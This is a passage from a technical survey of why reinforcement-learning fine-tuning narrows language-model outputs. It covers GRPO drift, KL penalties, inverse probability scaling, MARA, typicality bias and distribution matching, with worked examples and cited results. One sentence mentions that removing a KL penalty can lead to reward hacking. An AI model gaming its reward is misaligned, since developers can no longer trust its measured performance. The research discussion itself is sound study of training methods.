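Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples, so chance alone can favor one correct answer over another. Suppose a model gives correct answers A and B with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and is trained by plain REINFORCE with no baseline, one sample at a time. With learning rate η, each sampled A raises the log-odds of A over B by 0.8η and each sampled B lowers them by 1.2η. The average change is 0.6 × 0.8η − 0.4 × 1.2η = 0, but the log-odds in individual runs still move up or down by chance. After 10,000 steps with η = 0.01, they have moved by roughly 1 in a typical run, which turns odds of 1.5 into about 4 or about 0.55. Population geneticists call the equivalent process genetic drift, in which one gene variant can displace another by chance even if neither is fitter.

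In Lochab and colleagues' small model, exact gradient flow predicts that equally likely correct outputs will stay equally likely. They tested this by running GRPO for 300 steps, five times from each of three starting points. From an even start, every run collapsed onto one correct output. The first output won three runs and the other two won one each, so chance can start the collapse. When the correct outputs started at ratios of 4:2:1 or even 1.5:1.2:1, the initial leader won all five runs. The entropy among correct outputs ended at 16% of its maximum from the 4:2:1 start and 32% from the 1.5:1.2:1 start.

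They compare this with a Pólya urn. In the standard version, one draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another of the same color, so the early draws have a lasting effect. The comparison explains why chance decides which output wins when they start out equally likely, but the standard urn settles at a random mixture of colors, while GRPO came much closer to a single output.

Their formula for GRPO has the same structure as the gradient flow. In a group of K samples, the expected change in the log-odds of two correct outputs is

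η × A⁺ × K × (p₁ − p₂)

where A⁺ is the advantage that all correct samples share. They conclude that the divergence accelerates as the gap between p₁ and p₂ widens. But A⁺ shrinks as the model improves. In a large group it is about 1 at an error rate of 50% and 0.1 at 1%. In a small group it is often exactly zero, since GRPO makes no update when all the rewards are equal. With eight samples, the number they use for real language models, 92% of groups contain no error when the error rate is 1%. Both the systematic push and the random drift therefore fade on questions the model has mastered.

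An imperfect verifier can keep the drift going. If it rejects a correct answer in a group where every answer is correct, the rewards will be unequal, and GRPO will reinforce the answers that happened to pass.

Once an output is rare, training has little chance to bring it back. If the model gives B once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight attempts includes it only 0.8% of the time. Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible at this stage, though it would be more accurate to call it very slow to reverse while the probability is above zero.

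Other theoretical work reaches similar conclusions. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that under REINFORCE or GRPO without a KL penalty, and with small enough steps, the probability of the most likely output tends to 1. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) identifies two causes of this concentration, which Lochab and colleagues summarize as selection and reinforcement biases that amplify the base model's uneven preferences among correct answers.

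### From single answers to strategies

A language model rarely writes the same long solution twice, and it has no separate logit for each text. All its outputs depend on the same parameters, so reinforcing one text changes the probability of others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measure this with a coupling between two outputs:

K_ij = ∇ log π(y_i) · ∇ log π(y_j)

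A training step on y_j with learning rate η and advantage a_j changes log π(y_i) by approximately η a_j K_ij, where K_ij is the coupling between the two outputs. If the coupling is positive, rewarding one output also raises the probability of the other. In the toy example, the coupling between A and B is −0.12, so rewarding one lowers the probability of the other.

Huang and colleagues define a strategy as a group of outputs that are positively coupled with one another and have nearly the same couplings to all other outputs. To check whether such groups match categories a person would recognize, they had another language model sort correct solutions to math problems from the MATH-500 dataset by solution method. Couplings were much stronger between solutions that used the same method than between solutions that used different methods, where they were weak or negative. It is therefore reasonable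 to treat A and B in the toy example as two methods of proof, each covering many possible texts.

They then prove that GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, concentrate nearly all the probability for a question on one strategy. This happens with high probability, under conditions on the learning rate and output length that they say match standard practice.

The more surprising part of the paper concerns accuracy. On AIME26, a set of 2026 competition problems, models from the Qwen and Phi families improved for a while and then abruptly got worse. This happened with all five training recipes, including two that penalized divergence from a reference model. Narrowing can't explain the drop on its own, since a model that always gives A is always right. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that accuracy over many varied questions requires a minimum number of usable strategies, and that training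 eventually goes below it. They prove a lower bound proportional to

m × N^(P − γ)

for N questions and accuracy P, where m is the number of strategies available per question at the start and γ is a small allowance for answers that questions have in common.

This bound includes an unspecified constant. Huang and colleagues estimate m at 4, so reducing every question to one strategy would lower the total by a factor of about four, and the constant could easily offset that. The theorems make their explanation plausible but don't show that accuracy has to fall.

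Their experiments give it some additional support. They track how similar the updates from different samples are, using the index

‖Σ v_i‖² / Σ ‖v_i‖²

where v_i is the gradient of sample i's log-probability with respect to the model's logits. The index is 1 when the gradients are unrelated and equals the number of samples when they are identical. In training runs it crossed an alarm threshold of 1.013 well before accuracy fell. Their remedy, Mesh Learning, prompts the model with several solution methods for each question and keeps any one method from dominating the updates. It remained stable where the other recipes collapsed, and beat strong baselines by up to 13.4 percentage points with Qwen and 11.5 with Phi. Some of that gain may come from the suggested methods themselves, because another language model writes them.

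### Dividing the reward by an output's frequency

Sinha and colleagues propose to remove the factor p_i directly. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides the reward of each outcome by its current probability and treats that probability as a fixed number when computing the gradient. The gradient flow becomes

dz_i/dt = r_i − p_i R

where R is the sum of the rewards of all possible outcomes. The logits stop moving when p_i = r_i / R, so each outcome's probability ends up proportional to its reward. The paper proves that the flow converges to this distribution from any starting point.

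In the toy example, R is 2. The logits of A, B and C initially change at rates of 0.4, 0.6 and −1, so B now gains on A, and the model converges to 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The filtered base model would still favor A, but nothing in this formula preserves that preference. For real text that could be a serious drawback, since a clumsy correct answer would become as likely as a natural one. Sinha and colleagues allow for a KL penalty that keeps the model near the base model, and they use one in their language-model experiments.

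Inverse probability scaling divides the reward r by the model's probability p. The average of r/p over samples from p is Σ p_i × r_i / p_i = R, which is the same for every model, so there is nothing to maximize, even though the method is presented as a corrected objective. It works only because the gradient treats the p in the denominator as a constant. The resulting update is gradient descent on R times the forward KL from the target r/R to the model, so the method is a form of distribution matching, although it looks like a small change to the reward.

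The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates each outcome's probability by its frequency within the group of samples. Suppose A and B are correct, C is wrong, and eight samples contain A five times, B once and C twice. Each A receives a reward of 1/(5/8) = 1.6, B receives 8 and each C receives 0. The group average is 2, so after GRPO subtracts it, B has an advantage of 6 and each A has −0.4. Training therefore makes A less likely, even though it is correct, because it is too common.

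This depends on outcomes recurring. If all eight samples were different correct texts, each would have a frequency of 1/8, all the rewards would grow by the same factor, and GRPO's normalization would cancel the change. The method therefore needs a rule for when two texts count as the same outcome. A rule based only on the final answer to a mathematics problem would merge every correct proof into one outcome and would not preserve different proof methods.

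The simplest experiment used a grid with two goals of equal reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO reached both goals early in training but ended up going to the one with 35 paths almost every time, even with an entropy bonus. IPS-GRPO kept visiting both at similar rates, although it used only a few of the paths to each.

A second grid had several equally good peaks, four in the two-dimensional version and sixteen in the four-dimensional one. Sinha and colleagues compared the distribution of final positions with a target proportional to the reward. In two dimensions, GRPO settled on a single peak and had an error of 0.028, while IPS-GRPO found all four and had an error of 0.003. In four dimensions, IPS-GRPO reduced the error much less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. These errors appear to be averages over grid cells, since the total error for a model stuck on one of four equal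 peaks would be at least 1.5.

The language-model test used HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles for which a program can list every valid answer. Its three tasks are to find causal graphs that fit a set of observations, block structures that match a view from above, and logical formulas that fit partial data. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B Instruct and measured the recovery rate, the share of all valid answers that appeared among the model's samples.

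| Method | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

The differences are much larger than the variation across five random seeds. However, the comparison doesn't include the base model, so it's unclear how much variety GRPO destroyed and how much IPS-GRPO created. The size of the gain also depends on the settings. IPS-GRPO sets a minimum for the estimated frequencies, because very small ones would produce enormous rewards. On the causal graphs, the 43.9% comes from the best of 15 combinations of this minimum and the group size. With groups of four, recovery was 17.6%, barely above GRPO. Recovery also didn't rise steadily with group size. With a minimum of 0.2, groups of 16, 32 and 64 gave 43.9%, 25.6% and 42.2%.

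The third application was drug discovery, where a small model proposes molecules and a program scores how well each would bind to a viral protein, how drug-like it is and whether chemists could make it. Sinha and colleagues took REINVENT, an established method, and replaced its learning rule with IPS-GRPO. On one task, the number of distinct molecules scoring above 0.80 rose from 5,695 to 7,371, and the number above 0.85 rose from 418 to 1,580. On a harder task, which allowed only certain chemical reactions, REINVENT found about one molecule above 0.80 and IPS-GRPO found 1,478. These gains are large, but the comparison did not include plain GRPO, so it is unclear how much of them came from the inverse scaling, which has little effect if the molecules in a batch are nearly all different.

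FlowRL's failure matters most for the comparison with distribution matching. FlowRL trains a model to sample outputs in proportion to a function of their reward, so its target includes every peak of the grid. But the trained model ended up covering only one peak, with the same reported errors as GRPO in two and four dimensions. On HypoSpace, it recovered fewer valid answers than GRPO in two of the three tasks. Sinha and colleagues don't isolate the cause, and a different implementation or more training might have done better. Still, training a model toward a target that covers many outputs doesn't guarantee that the model will cover them.

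## What a KL penalty changes and what it leaves

The usual safeguard against collapse is a KL penalty, which lowers a model's score in proportion to its divergence from the base model. The objective becomes

J_β(θ) = Σ πθ(y) r(y) − β KL(πθ || π0)

In the toy example with β = 0.5, the filtered base model scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.65, and a model that always outputs A scores 1 − 0.5 × 1.20 = 0.40. Both models have an expected reward of 1, so the penalty gives the broader, filtered model the higher score.

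### The target inside the penalized objective

Neither model is the optimum. To find it, write out the divergence and collect everything under one sum:

J_β = Σ πθ(y) [ r(y) − β log( πθ(y) / π0(y) ) ] = −β Σ πθ(y) log( πθ(y) / ( π0(y) e^(r(y)/β) ) )

The product π0(y) e^(r(y)/β) is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all outputs, and define

p(y) = π0(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

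Substituting Z p(y) into the logarithm gives

J_β = β log Z − β KL(πθ || p)

Z doesn't depend on θ, so the model that maximizes the penalized reward also minimizes reverse KL to p. The gradients of the two objectives differ only by the factor −β. Training with a KL penalty is therefore distribution matching at every step, with p as the target.

At β = 0.5, the toy answers have weights 0.3 × e² = 2.22, 0.2 × e² = 1.48 and 0.5. Dividing by their sum, 4.19, gives the target (0.53, 0.35, 0.12). Its score is 0.5 × log 4.19 = 0.72, the highest any model can reach. The target still gives the wrong answer 12% of the time, because removing the remaining errors would increase the KL penalty by more than it would increase the reward.

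### Reward as evidence

In their paper on KL penalties, Korbak and colleagues interpret this formula as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result. The base model is the prior, e^(r/β) is the likelihood, and p is the posterior.

A likelihood can't exceed 1, so no reward can be above zero. Subtracting the top reward from every reward ensures this and leaves p unchanged, since Z changes by the same factor. The toy rewards become 0, 0 and −1, and the likelihoods at β = 0.5 are 1, 1 and 0.135. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.068, and dividing by their sum gives the same target as before. A smaller β makes the evidence stronger, and halving it has the same effect as observing the same evidence twice.

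However, the evidence is a formal device, a yes-or-no variable for whether the model is optimal. Nobody observes this variable, and the derivation simply assumes that its value is yes. The argument justifies the penalty only if one already accepts e^(r/β) as the right likelihood.

It is useful in practice because it separates the choice of a target from the method of approximating it. If a model is disappointing, its target may have been bad, or training may have failed to reach a good one. Developers can sample from some targets without training. For example, they can sample from the filtered base model by drawing outputs from the base model until one is acceptable.

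Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing β and doesn't yet explain a finding by Bai and colleagues (2022) that reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the starting model. The formula for p gives this relationship in one simple case. If the base model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, moving from π0 to p raises the average reward by exactly σ√(2 KL(p || π0)). But this compares the optimal models for different values of β, and a training run at a single β doesn't necessarily pass through them.

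### Does the divergence do the useful work?

Korbak and colleagues argue that penalized training succeeds because it minimizes divergence, not because it maximizes reward. They support this with what they call a double dissociation argument. Models degenerate under reinforcement learning without divergence minimization, while divergence minimization works well without reinforcement learning, as in ordinary supervised training and the distribution-matching method of Khalifa and colleagues.

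The first premise now looks too strong, because several recent methods for training reasoning models omit the KL penalty and still produce accurate models, although the models' outputs may become less varied. In the toy example, natural-gradient training on expected reward alone converges to the filtered base model.

A KL penalty preserves fluency because its target includes the base model's probabilities, so the argument is also wrong to attribute this effect to the divergence. Maximizing expected reward with an entropy bonus also amounts to minimizing reverse KL, but the target is proportional to e^(r/τ) and doesn't contain the base model π0. A model could match that target perfectly and still write badly, because the target gives clumsy correct texts the same probability as natural ones. The reward is necessary too, since without it the KL penalty's target is just the base model.

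So the argument supports choosing a target carefully more than minimizing a divergence, because a model that matches a narrow target will also be narrow.

### When the target itself is narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that common settings produce such targets. They compare two outputs, which makes Z cancel:

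log( p(y₁) / p(y₂) ) = log( π0(y₁) / π0(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

Suppose a judge lowers B's reward from 1 to 0.9 and leaves A at 1. Dividing this 0.1 gap by a small β produces a large difference in log-probability.

| β | Target odds of A over B, equal rewards | Target odds of A over B, B's reward 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 33,000 |

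GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At this setting, if the base model assigns equal probability to two outputs, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Even a perfectly trained model would collapse under this objective, so better optimization wouldn't prevent this.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion, that a model trained with a KL penalty can't collapse. It correctly proves that the penalty leaves every output with a nonzero probability, but that doesn't rule out collapse. An answer that appears once in 33,000 samples has a nonzero probability, and almost no user will ever see it.

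When the rarer output has the higher reward, β determines which of the two the target favors. If B earns 1 and A earns 0.9, they are equally likely at β = 0.1 / log 1.5 = 0.25. A stronger penalty favors A, and a weaker one favors B.

When two outputs have equal rewards, as in the middle column, their odds stay at the base model's value for every β. GX-Chen and colleagues treat this as a second route to collapse. If the base model gives one correct proof 5,000 times as often as another, the target distribution keeps that ratio, however weak the penalty. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the intended distribution. If developers want the filtered base model, the target is exactly as varied as it should be. The case for calling this collapse is stronger when developers want unusual solutions and the base model's preference reflects only how common a method is in its training data.

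Reversing the order of the KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with the penalty β KL(π0 || πθ), the optimum is β π0(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Equally rewarded outputs again keep their base odds. With B's reward at 0.9, the odds of A over B are 5.5 at β = 0.1 and about 50 at β = 0.01. The latter is much lower than 33,000, but A still gets nearly all the probability. This penalized objective also differs from minimizing forward KL to a target, so the usual claim that forward KL covers many modes doesn't apply to it.

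### As the penalty approaches zero

With a 0/1 reward and a base model that is right with probability c, the target's odds of a wrong answer are

((1 − c) / c) × e^(−1/β)

As β falls toward zero, these odds vanish and the ratios among correct answers stay the same, so the target approaches the filtered base model. In the toy example it is already very close at β = 0.1, where about one answer in 22,000 is wrong.

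When β is exactly 0, there is no penalty, so the objective scores the filtered base model no higher than a model that always gives A.

The preference for the filtered model is weak when β is just above zero. For any always-correct model q, the penalized score is 1 − β × (0.69 + KL(q || filtered)), so always giving A scores 0.51β less than the filtered model. At β = 0.001 the difference is 0.0005, which the noise in a small batch can easily hide.

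Recovery is slow as well. In the softmax model from the previous section, once errors have nearly disappeared, the penalty changes the log-odds of A over B at the rate

−2β × p_A × p_B × log(ρ / 1.5)

where p_A and p_B are the trained model's current probabilities and ρ is their ratio. If A has reached 99% and β is 0.001, the rate is about −0.00008. At the start of training without a penalty, A gained on B about 600 times as fast. A trained model can therefore stay much narrower than its target for a long time.

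Sinha and colleagues say that the KL penalty only opposes the pressure toward collapse and needs careful tuning. When outputs have equal rewards, the optimum keeps the base model's balance between them at any positive β. But tuning still matters, because β must be large enough to have an effect before training ends.

### Rescaling the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the target by changing the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for an acceptable reward. In each batch, it picks as an anchor z the acceptable output that the base model finds most likely. It then gives every acceptable output y the new reward

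r(z) + β ( log π0(z) − log π0(y) )

and leaves the other rewards alone. The bonus for a rare output exactly cancels its low base probability, so all acceptable outputs become equally likely under the target.

In the toy example, suppose A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0.9, with a threshold of 0.9 and β = 0.1. A is the anchor, and B's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 × log 1.5 = 1.04. The target becomes almost exactly half A and half B, even though A has both a higher score from the judge and a higher probability under the base model. Sinha and colleagues' inverse probability scaling has the same drawback.

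In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 at random and was rewarded for either answer. With an ordinary KL penalty and β between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one run ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favored. The target distribution never reverses the base model's odds between equally rewarded answers, so it can explain some preference for 1 but not a run that settles on 2. Random drift during training could explain such a run. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often, with no loss of correctness.

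The results on open-ended questions were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user conversations, with one reward model scoring its answers in training and a different one in testing. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a form of REINFORCE in which the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt.

| Method | Reward on test | N-gram diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
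|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA had the highest rewards on the test set, but it didn't restore the base model's semantic diversity. The standard errors in the last column are about 0.25, so only the forward version clearly exceeds RLOO. GRPO had also barely reduced the number of distinct answers, so there was little collapse to repair.

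In drug discovery, adding MARA to REINVENT raised the number of distinct high-scoring molecules by 4% to 12%, depending on the task and threshold. These gains are modest, and several are smaller than the variation between runs. Broader measures of chemical variety stayed about the same.

### Diversity after penalized training

The best-known early measurement comes from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first on human-written summaries and then by PPO against a reward model, with β = 0.05. The penalty measured divergence from the supervised model, so that model is π0 here. They drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and scored their variety in wording, meaning and logical content.

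Summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning. Logical variety, estimated by counting contradictions and entailments between outputs, didn't differ meaningfully. RLHF also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. The reward model alone can't explain this second effect, because sampling 16 summaries from the supervised model and keeping the one with the highest reward didn't reduce variety across posts in either wording or meaning. RLHF did give better summaries, though, including on news articles unlike the training data.

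They also compared models trained to follow instructions and found no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspect this is because their measures work poorly on long outputs. It may also be because the supervised model was trained on outputs from text-davinci-003, itself an RLHF model, so both models may have inherited its low diversity.

In practice, raising the KL penalty coefficient β isn't a reliable way to restore diversity. When Kirk and colleagues increased β, quality fell as expected, but surprisingly, the variety of summaries for each post fell too. At the optimum, a strong enough penalty would return the supervised model, which produces more varied summaries. Either training missed the optimum, or the penalties were still too weak to restore that variety.

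Newer studies mostly agree that the loss of diversity comes after supervised fine-tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that traces it to direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model but has the same optimum as penalized RLHF. After alignment, models' answers to the same question all had one meaning for between 40% and 79% of questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. Skobelev and colleagues also link the loss of diversity to preference optimization rather than to supervised fine-tuning.

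*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models, asked to choose among equally likely options, gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the favored option led by more than 14 units of log-probability, or odds of over a million to one. Raising the temperature to 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. The paper attributes this to post-training in general and doesn't isolate the effect of a KL penalty. But under GX-Chen and colleagues' formula, with β = 0.01, a reward difference of 0.14 is enough to create a 14-unit gap between options that started out equally likely.

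### Majorities and typical text

With human feedback, some of these reward differences come from ordinary disagreement between people. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B. In the standard preference model, the reward gap is log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. If the base model gives the two answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the target odds of A over B are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to one, so the answer that 40% of people prefer appears less than 2% of the time. Xiao and colleagues (2024) call this preference collapse, and it occurs even if the reward model measures the preferences perfectly.

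Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a matching regularizer, which adds −log πθ(y) to the reward. Averaged over outputs, this term is an entropy bonus of strength 1, and the optimal policy is proportional to e^r. A now appears 60% of the time and B 40%. This makes sense for questions of taste, but less so for questions of fact, where a mistaken minority view would also get its share of outputs. The formula also leaves out the base model, so the method would need another way to exclude unnatural text.

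Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, locate the cause in the preference data instead. They argue that people prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better, and call this typicality bias. They model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π0(y)

plus noise, where a positive α means that raters favor what the base model finds likely. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from the HelpSteer dataset in which both responses had the same correctness rating. They then checked whether raters judged the more typical response more helpful. They did, with α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities.

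Substituting this reward into the formula for p gives a target proportional to

π0(y)^γ × e^(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

An exponent above 1 sharpens the base model's distribution, as lowering the temperature does. In the toy example with α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent γ is 6.7, and the odds of A over B rise from 1.5 to 15 even though the two answers are equally good.

This calculation works for one-token answers but may exaggerate the effect on longer ones. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole output. If raters respond to the average, the formula should use α divided by the answer's length in tokens. For a 100-token answer at β = 0.1, γ is then only 1.06. A smaller β would restore much of the effect.

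Typicality bias is compatible with explanations based on the training algorithm, though Zhang and colleagues present it as an alternative to them. The bias creates a reward gap between equally good answers, and a small β magnifies its effect. Typicality bias can't explain collapse when a program checks the answers, because no human rater is involved.

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that leaves the model unchanged. Instead of asking for one joke, the user asks for, say, five jokes with their probabilities. In creative writing this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and the paper reports that it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Much of the variety therefore remains after post-training but is hard to reach with an ordinary prompt. The method's success is only weak evidence that typicality bias narrowed the single answers, since the method could work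 whatever the cause.

### Why some reasoning recipes omit the penalty

Developers who train on verifiable rewards have less reason to stay near the base model, because a verifier is harder to exploit than a reward model. The GRPO variants DAPO and Dr. GRPO omit the KL penalty. Omitting it also means developers don't have to run the base model on every sample.

A penalty that is harmless on easy questions can also block most of the possible gain on hard ones. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the target solves it only about 2% of the time at β = 0.1, but 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05.

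Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, found that weaker penalties gave higher accuracy when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. But in asynchronous training, where older copies of the model generate the samples to save time, Qwen3-4B became unstable without a penalty on Countdown, a number puzzle. Setting β = 0.005 kept training stable under two of the four implementations they tried. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on mathematics. These failures were losses of accuracy, and they didn't measure the variety of answers. Shah and colleagues add that regularly replacing the reference model with a newer copy can close the gap between training with and without a penalty.

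### Which penalty does the program compute?

Training programs estimate the KL divergence from samples, as they do the expected reward. Shah and colleagues compare two estimators. With s = π0(y) / πθ(y), they are

K1 = −log s and K3 = s − 1 − log s

Programs apply K1 and K3 token by token. Both average to the KL divergence, but K3 is never negative and usually varies less. For a toy model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12, K1 is 0.57 for A and B and −1.43 for C, while K3 is 0.13 for A and B and 1.76 for C. Weighted by those probabilities, both average 0.33.

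An estimate of the KL divergence can be correct on average and still give the wrong gradient, depending on whether the program subtracts it from the reward or differentiates it directly as part of the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

| Estimator and position | Effect on the gradient | Training in Shah and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct reverse KL gradient | Stable |
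| K1 in the loss | Zero on average, so it adds only noise | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL gradient for each token | Stable |

In the toy example, the trained model gives C less often than the base model does, so a penalty for leaving the base model should encourage C. Using K1 in the reward does this, because K1 is negative for C and subtracting it raises C's reward. Using K3 instead gives C the largest penalty of the three answers and pushes the model even further from the base.

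GRPO's standard implementation puts K3 in the loss, so its penalty behaves more like forward KL than the reverse KL in its stated objective. The formula for p therefore describes the run's intended target better than its actual one. With on-policy samples, Shah and colleagues got better accuracy by putting K1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, the average relative gain for Qwen2.5-7B was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training data. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was larger on mathematics (16%) than on science (4%).

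Developers can also keep the penalty and change the distribution it pulls the model toward. *SAGE* (2026) argues that a reverse KL penalty stabilizes training but keeps the model close to its starting distribution, and that removing the penalty can lead to reward hacking. It instead reshapes the reference distribution with a guide function, and reports higher accuracy on mathematics benchmarks for single attempts and for the best of several.

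## How distribution matching works

With a KL penalty, developers set the target distribution only indirectly, through the reward and β. In distribution matching, they define the target first and then train the model to approximate it. The first step needs only samples from the base model. The second is much like REINFORCE, with a different number in place of the reward.

### Scores that don't sum to one

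Comparing two texts is easier than giving either of them an exact probability. Developers therefore usually define the target with an energy-based model, a function P that gives every output y a score of zero or more. The scores can have any positive, finite sum Z, and dividing by Z turns them into probabilities:

p(y) = P(y) / Z, where Z = Σ P(y)

The name comes from physics, where such scores have the form e^(−E(y)) and E is an energy.

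In the toy example, A and B can keep their base model probabilities, 0.3 and 0.2, as scores, and C can score zero. The scores sum to Z = 0.5, and the target is the filtered base model. A is 1.5 times as likely as B, which can be calculated from their scores without Z.

Sampling from such a target is harder than scoring it. A language model generates one token at a time, while a verifier can check only a finished text. Drawing the first token correctly would require computing how much of the total score comes from texts that begin with each possible token. Training an ordinary language model to approximate p avoids this calculation.

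### The closest distribution that meets the constraints

Khalifa and colleagues derive the scores from a constrained problem. Developers choose features, which are numbers φ(y) that a program can compute from a text y, and specify the average each feature should have. These requirements are called moment constraints. For example, one feature is 1 if a text is about sports and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 if it mentions a female character and 0 otherwise. Required averages of 1 and 0.5 mean that every text is about sports and half mention a female character.

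Many distributions satisfy a given set of constraints. Khalifa and colleagues choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model, KL(p || π0), so that the target keeps as much of the base model's fluency and variety as the constraints allow. If the base model gave every text the same probability, this choice would follow the principle of maximum entropy, which Jaynes proposed in 1957.

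For a yes/no constraint b(y), which is 1 for acceptable texts and 0 for others, the solution is

P(y) = π0(y) b(y)

which is the filtered base model before rescaling. For a required proportion, the solution is

P(y) = π0(y) exp( Σ λᵢ φᵢ(y) )

with one number λᵢ for each feature. The exponential follows from the minimization. At the closest distribution, a small shift of probability that leaves the required averages unchanged must also leave the divergence unchanged to first order. This is true only if log(p(y) / π0(y)) is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features.

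Suppose 10% of the biographies a base model writes are about women, and the developers want 50%. If φ is 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 for a biography of a man, the total scores are 0.1 × e^λ for women and 0.9 for men, which are equal when e^λ = 9, or λ = 2.20. Under the target, each biography of a woman is five times as likely as before, and each biography of a man is 0.56 times as likely. Relative probabilities within each group stay the same, so a model that repeated one stock biography of a woman half the time would not match the target.

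Khalifa and colleagues find λ by drawing a large batch from the base model, giving each text the weight e^(λφ), and adjusting λ until the weighted average of the feature is close to the required value. If 100 of 1,000 sampled biographies are of women, their weighted share is 100e^λ / (900 + 100e^λ), and setting this to one half again gives e^λ = 9. The method is unreliable for rare features. If the batch contained only one biography of a woman, that text would have to carry half the total weight. The researchers stop adjusting λ when the squared error falls below 0.01, so a single proportion could still be off by almost ten percentage points.

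When developers combine both kinds of constraint, as in the sports example, the strict constraint would need an infinite λ, because the exponential score of a text is never zero when λ is finite. A large finite value is close enough in practice.

### Why a reward for each text can't set a proportion

Let s be the share of biographies about women, and let r_w and r_m be the average rewards for biographies of women and men. The expected reward is

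s × r_w + (1 − s) × r_m

The best share of biographies about women is 100% if r_w is larger than r_m and 0% if it is smaller. If the two are equal, every share is equally good. No choice of rewards makes 50% the unique optimum, because the reward for one more biography of a woman doesn't depend on how many the model already writes.

Korbak and colleagues therefore say that reward maximization can't define such constraints, which is true for expected reward alone but not when a KL penalty is added. With a reward of βλφ(y), the penalized objective has exactly the target π0(y) e^(λφ(y)). At β = 0.1, a reward of 0.22 for each biography of a woman would produce an even split. But finding that reward requires solving the constrained problem first, and the answer depends on the base model. If the base model already wrote 30% of its biographies about women, the right reward would be 0.085.

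In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to use five languages about equally often when solving mathematics problems. They then trained it with a reward for correctness alone, regardless of language, and a KL penalty toward the fine-tuned model. The model shifted mostly to Chinese on grade-school problems and mostly to Spanish on competition problems.

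### Training by importance sampling

The original training method, the distributional policy gradient (DPG), minimizes forward KL. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman introduced it in 2019, and Khalifa and colleagues adapted it to their targets. Only one part of KL(p || πθ) depends on θ, so the gradient is

∇KL(p || πθ) = −Σ p(y) ∇log πθ(y)

If developers can sample from p, they can do this with ordinary supervised learning on the samples. For a yes/no constraint, they can get samples by filtering the base model's outputs. Training on the remaining texts is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and Kruszewski and colleagues show that it also minimizes forward KL to the filtered base model. However, the base model may produce very few acceptable texts, and a model trained repeatedly on a fixed collection can overfit to it.

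DPG instead samples from the model being trained, which produces acceptable texts more often as it improves. Those samples come from the wrong distribution, and importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each one by how much more likely it is under the target than under the model. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by πθ(y) gives

−∇KL(p || πθ) = average over samples y from πθ of [ (p(y) / πθ(y)) ∇log πθ(y) ]

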